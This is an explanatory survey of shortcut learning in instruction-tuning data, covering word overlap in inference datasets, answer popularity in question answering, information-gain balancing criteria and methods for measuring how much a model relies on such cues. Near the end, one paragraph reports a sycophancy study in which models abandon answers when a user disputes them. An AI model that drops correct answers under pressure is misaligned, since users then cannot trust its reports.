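# Spurious cues in instruction-tuning data: how word overlap and famous answers teach language models shortcuts

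## Instruction-tuning data, the tasks in it, and what a shortcut is

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on instructions paired with good answers. Many of these pairs come from datasets that researchers built years earlier for other purposes, and those datasets contain unintended regularities. In one dataset, two sentences that share most of their words are usually labeled as agreeing. In another, the answer to a question is usually somebody famous. Such a regularity is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the answer within the dataset but does not determine it. A model takes a shortcut when it uses the cue instead of the reasoning the task calls for, which works only on new questions that follow the same pattern.

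### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Developers train most language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. The next stage, instruction tuning, uses a far smaller set of instructions with their answers. *FineInstructions* (2026) explains this order by noting that raw text is plentiful and needs no labels, whereas worked examples are scarce. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to assign higher probability to given target answers. Reinforcement learning often follows.

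For an instruction x and a target answer y, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, the training procedure lowers this loss, which *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives as the standard one:

L = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns. If the target is the single token "Yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11. The loss depends only on p, so a model that reaches 0.9 by working out what two sentences mean has the same loss on that example as one that gets there by counting their shared words.

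### How old datasets became instructions

Writing a large instruction set from scratch is expensive, so Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) converted 62 public datasets into instructions in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They called the tuned model FLAN, and people now use the name for the data too.

The conversion uses templates. An example in an older dataset might have two sentences and a label. A template is a fixed text with gaps for the two sentences, followed by a question such as "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" and, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, a list of the permitted answers. A program fills the gaps, and the old label becomes the target answer. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by having the model write a film review instead of judging one. They also capped each dataset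 at 30,000 training examples so that no single source would dominate.

Most of the templates change only the words around the example and leave its sentences and label as they were. If the "yes" pairs in the old dataset share more words than the "no" pairs, they still do in FLAN, whichever of these templates surrounds them. Later collections combined these inherited patterns. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor that merges the first FLAN with several rival collections, for a total of 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples.

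The templates can also add regularities. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) noticed that certain words, such as "question" and "hypothesis", are typical of the FLAN templates for particular tasks. They appended a harmless phrase to test instructions, telling the model to answer "without generating unrelated text", and then replaced "text" with one of these typical words. This hardly changes the instruction's meaning, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter model FLAN-UL2 fell from 53.1% under the standard instruction to an average of 33.3%. A smaller model, FLAN-T5 XL, lost just over a point. The scoring required an exact match, so some of the lost points may reflect badly formatted answers rather than wrong ones.

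### The tasks

Six kinds of task recur in the research on shortcuts. MNLI and the other abbreviations in the table are the names of datasets.

| Task | Datasets | Example (invented) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (NLI) | MNLI, SNLI | Premise: "A woman is slicing bread in her kitchen." Hypothesis: "A woman is indoors." | Yes |
| Paraphrase identification | QQP | "How do I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" | Same meaning |
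| Sentiment analysis | SST-2 | "A slow film that never finds its feet." | Negative |
| Question answering from a passage | SQuAD | Passage: "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work." Question: "When did the bridge open?" | 1932 |
| Question answering from memory | TriviaQA | "Who wrote the novel *Middlemarch*?" | George Eliot |
| Multiple choice | OpenBookQA and many others | "Which conducts electricity best: wood, copper, glass or rubber?" | Copper |

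In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The usual answers are "yes", "no" and "impossible to say". Paraphrase identification is closely related, since two sentences that mean the same thing imply each other. Wei and colleagues thought the two tasks so similar that they removed all paraphrase data from tuning when testing a model on inference as an unseen task. This similarity helps explain why the same cue, the number of shared words, appears in both. In multiple choice, the wrong options are called distractors, and choosing them carelessly can reveal the right answer.

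### Hand-picked data and data written by models

Not all instruction data comes from labelled datasets. The best-known exception is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took 750 examples from the community sites Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote another 200 themselves, and added 50 from an existing instruction collection. To be included, a Stack Exchange answer needed a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and could not use the first person. Human judges rated the answers of a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on this set as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it a style and format.

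LIMA also has regularities, such as the uniform tone its creators aimed for, but these can't predict a correct label, because tasks like writing a travel plan or a short story have no single correct label. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a tuning set from LIMA and 10,000 examples from each of five FLAN datasets. Their automatic search for cues needs standard answers to compare against, so they applied it only to the FLAN examples.

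The fullest public account of the instruction-tuning data developers use now is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which lists the sources of all 2,152,112 prompts in the fine-tuning set of its Instruct model. FLAN supplies 89,981 of them, about 4%. Much larger shares come from real conversations with chatbots, programming problems, logic puzzles and examples of tool use. In a trial on the previous generation of the model, adding FLAN to a base mixture raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 29.5 to 35.0. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) describes the contents of the Tulu 3 mixture, whose 939,344 examples also combine FLAN with newer material. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the data for OLMo 2's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, also included 17 billion tokens of FLAN.

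Models now write a large part of the answers in instruction-tuning data. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes 2.7 million science examples for which the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote every response. New answers may not remove old cues, because the prompts can stay the same. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, for example, a teacher model's responses replace the dataset's labels, but the original prompts remain. If a question asks for a famous person, a teacher that answers correctly gives the same name as the original label.

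Newly generated questions may also repeat the cues in existing datasets. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated synthetic pretraining questions from the training portions of many public datasets. The pipeline was explicitly designed to capture the datasets' task structure, difficulty and answer format, and it could easily have copied their cues too. The report's evidence for the data is that benchmark scores rose, but a model that had learned the cues would also score higher on a benchmark that contained them.

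All these counts cover only open releases. Longpre and colleagues complained as early as 2023 that much of the high-profile research relied on non-public data, and outsiders cannot tell how much FLAN-like material remains in the mix for models trained on such data.

### Two shortcuts

The premise "the lawyer saw the actor" does not imply the hypothesis "the actor saw the lawyer", since the actor may have been looking the other way. But the two sentences contain exactly the same words, so their lexical overlap (the share of words that two texts have in common) is 100%.

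Suppose a model's tuning data contains many pairs such as "the lawyer saw the actor at the station" and "the lawyer saw the actor", labeled "yes". The rule "answer yes if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise" gets all of them right without taking into account who saw whom. The rule also gives "yes" for the swapped sentence, "the actor saw the lawyer", but that answer is wrong.

The other example comes from Sun and colleagues, who imagine a question set in which every answer is a well-known person. A model tuned on it can learn to prefer the most famous name that roughly fits the question. On further questions from the same source, the model appears to know the answers. But when asked which player on a team protected the quarterback, it tends to name the better-known quarterback instead. The cue here is answer popularity, or how well known the entity in the answer is. Unlike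 word overlap, it is a property of the answer rather than of the text given to the model, so inspecting the questions alone won't reveal it.

*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveys several of the many other cues, including negation words that go with the label "contradiction" and answers that always appear in the same sentence position in a reading passage.

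### How the patterns get into the data

Crowdworkers, whom researchers pay online to write or label examples in bulk, produced many of the older datasets. A worker who must write a sentence that follows from a given premise can easily do so by deleting a few words from the premise. Du and colleagues trace word overlap in inference data to this habit, but their evidence is indirect. Hypotheses labeled "entailment" are shorter on average than those labeled "neutral", which deletion would explain, but other habits could explain it too.

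*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) puts part of the blame for spurious cues on vague instructions from researchers, not just on the crowdworkers who write the data. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) looked for the cause in the instructions that crowdworkers had received for 14 language benchmarks. Such instructions typically include a few example items, 8.4 on average. For each benchmark, Parmar and colleagues identified the most common word pattern in the examples, then searched for it in the finished data.

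On average, 72.7% of the example items shared one pattern, which recurred in about 60% of the collected data. In Quoref, a dataset about tracking who or what a text refers to, 36% of the example items asked for a name in the form "What is the name", and workers amplified the pattern, using it in nearly 60% of the questions they wrote. To check whether these patterns simply reflect how people naturally ask such questions, Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the benchmarks with no example items in the instructions. The dominant pattern was much rarer in the new questions.

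They then fine-tuned models only on examples that contained the pattern. Base-sized models scored 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it, a relative loss of 24.5%. Larger models lost 8.3%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of size, because DROP, the benchmark with by far the worst loss, is included only in the base average. Without it, the base models lose about 16%. With the full training data, the losses shrank to 7.1% and 2.6% for base and larger models respectively. The largest of these models had under a billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

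A pattern like "What is the name" narrows the range of questions without necessarily predicting the answer to any of them, so it is also not quite a spurious cue. The study does show that a few example items from a researcher can shape tens of thousands of training examples. Five of the 14 benchmarks, including DROP, are in the original FLAN.

### Three kinds of test

An in-distribution test uses held-out examples from the same dataset as the training data. These examples contain the same cues, so a model that relies on a shortcut can score very well. Balancing the labels does not prevent this. Sun and colleagues sampled equal numbers of each label for their inference, paraphrase and sentiment data, but a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" can still have all its high-overlap pairs under one label.

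A transfer test uses a different dataset for the same task. After ordinary fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1-8B scored 84.3% on MNLI, which was in its tuning data, and 71.2% on SNLI, which was not. In sentiment analysis, it scored 95.4% on both SST-2 and IMDB, a set of film reviews that was not in its tuning data. SNLI differs from MNLI in both subject matter and cues, so the 13-point drop is not all due to shortcuts. The steady sentiment score does not prove that the model has no shortcuts, because two sets of film reviews may well share a cue.

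A challenge set tests whether a model relies on a known cue by using examples in which that cue no longer predicts the answer. HANS does this for word overlap in inference, and PAWS does it for paraphrases. Somebody must suspect a cue before they can build a set to test it, and a model can pass while relying on another cue that nobody has thought of. Sun and colleagues found no suitable challenge set for question answering, so they had no direct test of the celebrity shortcut that their paper begins with.

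## When a correlation is spurious and when a model relies on it

Ravuru and Srivastava report in *UNMASK* (2026) that in MNLI, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for sentence pairs that contain the word "never" as for pairs without it. This correlation doesn't show whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word, so a correlation in the data and a model's reliance on it need separate definitions and tests.

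### Features that predict and features that determine

Sun and colleagues sort the features of a dataset into three groups. Some are unrelated to the answer, such as whether the premise has an odd number of letters. Others determine the answer, such as who saw whom in "the lawyer saw the actor". The rest are spurious cues, which predict the answer without determining it. Sun and colleagues expect a capable model to learn every feature that helps with the training questions, including spurious cues, and to ignore the others.

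Their example of a cue is the word "not", which is more common in negative film reviews than in positive ones. The example is awkward because "not" does help to determine the answer, since "not good" is the opposite of "good". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that researchers use "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in a review that praises his new film leaves the review positive. But when one sentence contradicts another because it contains "not", deleting that word removes the contradiction.

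Joshi and colleagues separate the two cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the sentence changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label changes that label to the one being studied. A director's name scores low on both. Negation scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, since many sentences with "not" don't contradict anything. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. They admit that this may make every feature of language spurious to some degree, because context can modify the effect of any word.

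They put word overlap in the same class as negation. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the actor paid the doctor", and changing a shared word, as in "the teacher paid the doctor", breaks the implication. But this change alters both the meaning and the overlap. One of their variants, "an actor paid the doctor", has slightly less overlap and is still implied. So overlap looks necessary if the replacement is a random word and unnecessary if it is a synonym. The label depends on what the words mean, not on how many the sentences share. Removing the cue from a dataset therefore requires rewording sentences without changing their meaning.

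### Information gain

To say how strongly a cue predicts the answer, Sun and colleagues borrow a quantity from information theory. The entropy of the answer Y measures in bits how uncertain it is:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

An even choice between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y|B) is the average entropy that remains once the value of the cue B is known. The information gain is the difference, and Sun and colleagues require it to be zero in a clean dataset:

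IG(Y,B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B) = 0

The gain also equals Σ P(b) Σ P(y|b) log₂ [P(y|b)/P(y)], where the outer sum is over cue values b and the inner sum is over answers y. The inner sum is never negative, and it is zero only if P(y|b) = P(y) for every answer. The gain is therefore zero exactly when P(Y|B) = P(Y), which means that learning the cue doesn't change the probability of any answer.

Sun and colleagues also require all answers to be equally common, so that a model does not learn to favor one label. Together, the two requirements mean that every answer must occur equally often for each value of the cue. A dataset with 70% "yes" at every level of overlap meets the first requirement, because its gain is zero, but not the second.

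In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs, half are entailments. The entailments are 300 of the 400 pairs with high word overlap and 200 of the 600 pairs with low overlap.

| Overlap | Entailed, before | Not entailed, before | Entailed, after | Not entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Low | 200 | 400 | 300 | 300 |

Before any change, H(Y) is 1 bit. Among the high-overlap pairs, 75% are entailments, which leaves 0.811 bits. Among the low-overlap pairs, one third are entailments, which leaves 0.918 bits. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.918 = 0.875 bits, so the gain is about 0.12 bits. Although this gain is small, the rule "yes if the overlap is high, otherwise no" gets 700 of the 1,000 pairs right.

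High-overlap entailments outnumber high-overlap non-entailments by 200. Each rewrite that changes a pair's overlap but keeps its label reduces this surplus by at most one, so removing it takes at least 200 rewrites. In the table, 100 entailed pairs move to low overlap and 100 non-entailed pairs move to high overlap, but any split that adds up to 200 works. The two rows may differ in size, because the rule compares labels only within a row. Sun and colleagues have a language model do the rewriting.

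Overlap is a continuous quantity, divided here into three bins: below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.6, and above 0.6. Even when the gain across bins is zero, overlap can still correlate with the label inside a bin. Suppose the 200 high-overlap entailments in the repaired table all have overlap above 0.9, and the 200 non-entailments have overlap between 0.6 and 0.8. The counts are balanced, but overlap still predicts the label of every pair in the bin.

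### Why the formula fails for famous answers

Answer popularity is a property of the answer itself, which is a problem for the criterion. There are far too many possible answers to balance one by one, so Sun and colleagues reduce each answer to "high popularity" or "low popularity". They reason that when popularity is the cue, it doesn't matter who the person is.

After this reduction, however, Y and B are the same variable. Knowing B determines Y, so H(Y|B) is zero and the gain equals H(Y). If half the answers in a dataset are famous, the gain is 1 bit, the maximum. It falls to zero only when every answer is famous or every answer is obscure. The all-celebrity dataset that Sun and colleagues set out to repair therefore satisfies the criterion, taken literally. The rule about counts also fails, because no answer can be both famous and obscure, so half of the cells must stay empty.

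In their worked illustration, Sun and colleagues make famous and little-known answers equally common. This does not remove the shortcut, because it balances only the correct answers and ignores the wrong candidates. Suppose each question has two plausible candidates. In half the questions, the correct candidate is famous and the other is a minor figure. In the other half, the correct candidate is a minor figure and the other is completely unknown. Half the answers are famous, yet "choose the more famous candidate" is right every time. The shortcut can also be absent when the answers are unbalanced. If every answer is famous, but the wrong candidate is more famous in half the questions, the rule is right only half the time.

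What matters, then, is how often the most famous candidate is correct. With k candidates, it should be correct in 1/k of the questions. Information gain can express this after all if the variables change. List the candidates in random order, let Y be the position of the correct one and let B be the position of the most famous one. If the most famous candidate is correct with probability p, then

IG(Y,B) = log₂ k − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ (k − 1)

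where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The gain is zero when p = 1/k. With four candidates and p = 0.6, it is about 0.40 bits. A stricter condition would require every rank of fame to be correct equally often, because a dataset in which the least famous candidate is never right also gives something away.

A multiple-choice question supplies the candidate answers to rank, and a passage usually does too. When a model answers from memory, the candidates are any names it might produce, so a researcher has to decide which to count.

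### Cues that really do raise the odds

Quiz writers ask about people they have heard of, so a famous name is a better guess than an obscure one. A cue like this is not obviously spurious.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024) that such a correlation can still be stable and useful. For example, the tide and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on the subject and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious for one of four other reasons: it had nothing to do with the task, it did not carry over to new data, a human would not have used it, or it was socially harmful.

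Often all four complaints apply. Bell and Wang give the example of a model that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and the token's position differed from hospital to hospital. The complaints don't all apply to fame. The advantage of guessing a famous name probably does carry over from one quiz dataset to the next, and people guess famous names too. Fame is irrelevant only when better evidence is available, such as a passage that names the right person.

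### Should any single word predict a label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that every correlation between a simple feature and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious. With two labels, each word on its own should leave the probability of either label at exactly 50%, which is the zero-gain condition applied to all words at once. The word "amazing" does predict a positive film review, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. The correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word, and learning it teaches a model nothing about how words combine.

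Data that meets this standard is very hard to collect. In Gardner and colleagues' mathematical model of the problem, a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced supply. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the writer discards the example with probability q. All the positive examples with the word survive and a fraction 1 − q of the negative ones do, so the share of positive examples among them is

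P(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − q)

For q = 0.1 the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data does not bring it back to 50%. It only makes the deviation easier to detect, as the usual test statistic shows:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias, and n the number of examples with the word. For a share of 52.6%, z is about 0.5 with 100 examples, which is indistinguishable from chance, and about 5 with 10,000. More cues are therefore detectable in larger datasets, even if their writers are no more biased.

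Gardner and colleagues ran this test on 28,000 words in SNLI, using a threshold strict enough to account for that many tests. Far more words crossed it than earlier searches for extreme correlations had suggested, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "near". They then gave single words instead of whole sentences to ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a higher probability on the most associated words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

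Sun and colleagues accept approximately equal counts because they think a model is unlikely to learn slight imbalances. Judging by these figures, ALBERT seems to have learned some. But as Gardner and colleagues concede, a single word is a very unnatural input, and a model given one may rely on word frequencies that would hardly matter in a full sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a word can predict a label without affecting it, and vice versa. If 75% of pizza reviews in a dataset are positive and 75% of sushi reviews are negative, the word "pizza" predicts sentiment, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" does not change the sentiment. Conversely, if "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" are each equally common in positive and negative reviews, none of them predicts sentiment on its own, so they meet Gardner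 and colleagues' standard. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the sentiment every time.

For Eisenstein, the correlations to worry about are those like "pizza", where the word predicts the label but changing it would not change the label. These are also the most likely to break, since the next group of diners may prefer sushi, whereas the correlation for "delicious" would break only if the word changed its meaning. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowledge of the task, not just word counts. Full balance is also very unlikely, because even Eisenstein's toy grammar would need three separate coincidences to reach it, and a richer grammar would need more.

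Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show that the standard is too weak and that strengthening it can destroy the data. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the words are balanced. But a model can memorize the four pairs, and on "not very good" the memorized pair "very good" produces the wrong answer. Balancing pairs of words as well can remove everything a model could learn. For example, if the label is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, the pair of bits contains all the information about the label. Balancing the pairs means adding every input again with the opposite label, which erases that information. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful middle point exists.

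Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. Much of people's knowledge of the world is made up of defaults, such as who the current president is, and a model without defaults would be worse at understanding what people leave unsaid. Defaults can mislead people, who often mistake a country's largest city for its capital, as with Istanbul, an error similar to the celebrity shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky still prefer a model that has the default, ideally one that can also decline to answer when it is unsure, but they would rather a model did not fall back on social stereotypes.

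The dispute is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, but their standard is meant for machines that understand language. The standard makes sense for test sets, because a model can't score well by counting words if no word predicts the label. The case is weaker for training data, and an experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows one reason. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, only on high-overlap MNLI pairs with equal numbers of each label, so overlap didn't predict the label. The model still did badly on low-overlap pairs, particularly entailments. When they repeated the experiment with an artificial cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, the model's accuracy was about the same with and without the marks.

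Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair might require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing, while a low-overlap pair might require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels removes the reward for using overlap as a cue, but it can't teach the model the knowledge that the remaining examples require.

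The president and quarterback examples differ in what other information the model has. A default is reasonable when the question leaves something open, but it becomes a shortcut when the model follows it even though the passage gives the answer. Telling these apart requires testing the model, because no property of the dataset can show which one the model is doing.

### Measuring reliance

A model relies on a cue to the extent that its answers change with the cue when the correct answer stays the same. The easiest way to estimate this is to compare the model's accuracy on test examples where the cue points to the right answer with its accuracy on those where the cue points to a wrong one, called bias-conflicting examples.

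On a challenge set with equal numbers of both, the comparison has a simple form. Suppose that the cue decides a share r of the model's answers and that the model gets all the others right. Following the cue is correct half the time, so

accuracy = (1 − r) + r/2 = 1 − r/2

An accuracy of 80% gives r = 0.4. All the errors are on bias-conflicting examples, so the gap in accuracy between the two groups is also r.

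This r is an upper bound, because the formula counts every error as caused by the cue. If the model also gets a share e of its other answers wrong, the accuracy is (1 − r)(1 − e) + r/2. At 80% accuracy, r drops to 0.25 if e is 0.1, and to zero if e is 0.2. The bound assumes that the cue decides equally many answers in each group. A model that uses the cue mainly where the cue is right will score well and appear less reliant on it than it is.

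Joshi and colleagues' results suggest how loose the bound can be. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of MNLI and tested it on HANS, where the premise always contains every word of the hypothesis. It got 99.9% of the entailments and 56.2% of the non-entailments right, a gap of 43.7 points. On ordinary MNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words, the gap was 3.5 points. For BERT-base, an older and smaller model, the gaps were 86.3 and 13.9 points. Some of the errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar, because its non-entailments depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI. For example, "probably the artists saw the authors" does not establish that they did. The smaller gaps on MNLI may understate the models' reliance on overlap, since ordinary pairs may contain other cues that lead to the right answer.

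### Editing only the cue

An experiment that changes only the cue avoids this problem. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two designs. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the answer and checks that it does. An invariance test is the right design for checking whether a model relies on a cue, but only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and deleting "not" usually changes it.

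Researchers usually report the flip rate, the share of examples on which the edit changes the model's answer. But even trivial edits change some answers. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of how irrelevant details such as names affect models' decisions, measured this noise on 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. About 5% of the decisions changed, so a flip rate of 6% would be almost no evidence of reliance.

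Counting flips also misses changes in probability that are too small to change the answer. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which uses language models to simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, therefore also reports the average change in the probability of the original answer. In one test, removing a shortcut feature changed 11% of a fully fine-tuned Qwen model's answers, but none of the answers from a version with only its output layer tuned. The probability measure ignores the direction of each change, so random increases and decreases add to it instead of canceling out.

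Ravuru and Srivastava test whether a cue pushes the model toward the label that the cue suggests. They first take examples where the cue is present but suggests the wrong label, and check whether the model gives that label more often than it does without the cue. If so, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. A small program confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model confirms that the meaning is preserved. They count the cue as one the model uses only if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the suggested label.

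Of ten cues found in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The cues for "contradiction" that BERT relied on did not affect RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. In sentiment analysis, no cue passed the test. These results are good evidence that a correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. They are weaker evidence about any one cue, because rewriting an example that contains several cues normally removes them together, so any of them may have caused the change in probability.

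A flip rate also depends on which examples are in the test. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied a different influence on answers, the user disputing what the model has just said. They compared about 760,000 replayed conversations on eleven leading models with controls that lacked the user's objection. The effect was several times larger on questions where the model was close to undecided. A model can therefore have a high flip rate on a test with many such questions and a low one on a test with few. Huang and Zhang also warn that a flip rate counts corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers alike. An invariance test for word overlap has the same weakness, so it should report flips toward and away from the right answer separately.

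Answer popularity needs a different edit, because the only way to make the correct person less famous is to name someone else, which changes the correct answer. Sun and colleagues accept that change and replace the person when they rewrite training data. To measure reliance, it makes more sense to keep the correct answer and replace one of the wrong candidates with a more famous one. If the model then switches to the new candidate, fame is the likely reason.

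### Prediction bias in question answering

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2024) applied the accuracy-gap approach to seven cues in SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage. Four of the cues were the answer's length, its distance from the nearest question word, which sentence it is in, and whether it comes before or after the subject of the question. The other three were the similarity in vocabulary between question and answer, the number of words the question and passage share, and the number of names in the passage of the type the question asks for. Answer popularity was not one of the seven cues.

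For each cue, a program gives every test question a number, and a threshold divides the questions into two groups. Mikula and colleagues draw 800 questions at random from each group, record the share that the model answers exactly right, and repeat this 100 times. They define prediction bias as the low end of the better group's range of results (its 2.5th percentile) minus the high end of the worse group's (its 97.5th), or zero if the ranges overlap. They choose the threshold that makes prediction bias largest.

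The subtraction makes the measure conservative. At an accuracy of 80%, results from samples of 800 vary by nearly three points either way, so a real gap of about five and a half points would be reported as zero. Searching for the best threshold has the opposite effect, because it picks the division with the largest gap.

Some questions are harder than others, and a gap can reflect that instead of a shortcut. To allow for this, Mikula and colleagues computed the same measure for people, using SQuAD's three human answers to each test question. The table gives their results in percentage points for five of the seven models they tested. The last column is recalculated from their figures for the individual cues.

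| Answers from | Answer length only | Average of all seven cues | Average without answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 12.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 11.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 10.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| T0 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 13.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Humans | 13.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

Nearly all of the human figure comes from answer length. People also disagree more about where a long answer begins and ends, so most of the models' gap on that cue is probably ordinary difficulty. The difference between models and people is much clearer when answer length is excluded. For BERT, most of the rest comes from the distance between the answer and the question words, where its prediction bias is 8.6, compared with 0.3 for people. The human baseline is imperfect because Mikula and colleagues took the lowest value among the annotators, which makes the models look worse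 by comparison, and because a question that is easy for people may still be hard for a model.

The two instruction-tuned models in the table, T0 and Flan-T5, are at opposite ends. Flan-T5 was tuned on data that included SQuAD, and it is almost level with people. T0 was never trained on SQuAD, so its gaps can't come from SQuAD's training examples. Either its other training data contained similar cues, or those questions were harder for it.

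To test whether several datasets share cues, Mikula and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-Large separately on four question-answering datasets and tested each version on SQuAD, with the same groups. The average prediction bias was 2.8 after training on SQuAD, 2.5 after Natural Questions, and 2.3 after AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to make an existing model fail. After TriviaQA it was 9.0. Most of that again came from answer length, where the bias was 43.2 points, perhaps because a model trained on short trivia answers cuts long ones off. But the average for the other six cues was also more than twice as high as after training on SQuAD (3.4 against 1.4). A model can therefore do well on a transfer test by using a shortcut it learned from another dataset.

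A model's score on transfer tests can improve while its measured reliance on a cue grows. One established method for reducing shortcuts lowers a model's confidence on training examples that a cue would solve. Applied to BERT and the distance cue, it raised the score on Natural Questions by 7.5 points, but it also raised the prediction bias for that cue from 8.6 to 9.7. Another method, which trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, cut the prediction bias for answer length from 12.5 to 0.9, far below the human 13.6. Accuracy on the harder group rose only from 69.0% to 70.4%, so most of the drop in bias came from the model getting worse on the easier questions.

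## Word overlap in inference and paraphrase tasks

In natural language inference, word overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, written |h ∩ p| / |h| in *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022). In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) quote three MNLI pairs that show why entailed hypotheses tend to have higher overlap.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Overlap |
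|---|---|---|---|
| "Finally she turned back to him." | "She turned to him." | Entailment | 4 of 4 words |
| "You outwitted me." | "You have never outwitted me." | Contradiction | 3 of 5 |
| "okay well i live in Carrollton" | "I have a house in Carrollton." | Neutral | 3 of 6 |

Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses to fit assigned labels, with nearly equal numbers for each label. They could usually write an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. A neutral hypothesis has to add information, which usually requires new words, and a contradiction usually requires adding a word like "never" or replacing one of the premise's words. A worker who reuses only the premise's words has to rearrange them or leave out a word like "not" to write a hypothesis that doesn't follow. MNLI has few such pairs, one of which is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory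 of consistency".

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They found 2,139 entailments, 172 contradictions and 69 neutral pairs. So 90% of the full-overlap pairs are entailments, compared with a third of all pairs. But only 0.6% of the training pairs have full overlap, so knowing whether a pair has it gives only about 0.006 bits of information about the label. Partial overlap presumably adds more information, since it covers many more pairs. A model can get all 241 full-overlap pairs that aren't entailments wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the training set.

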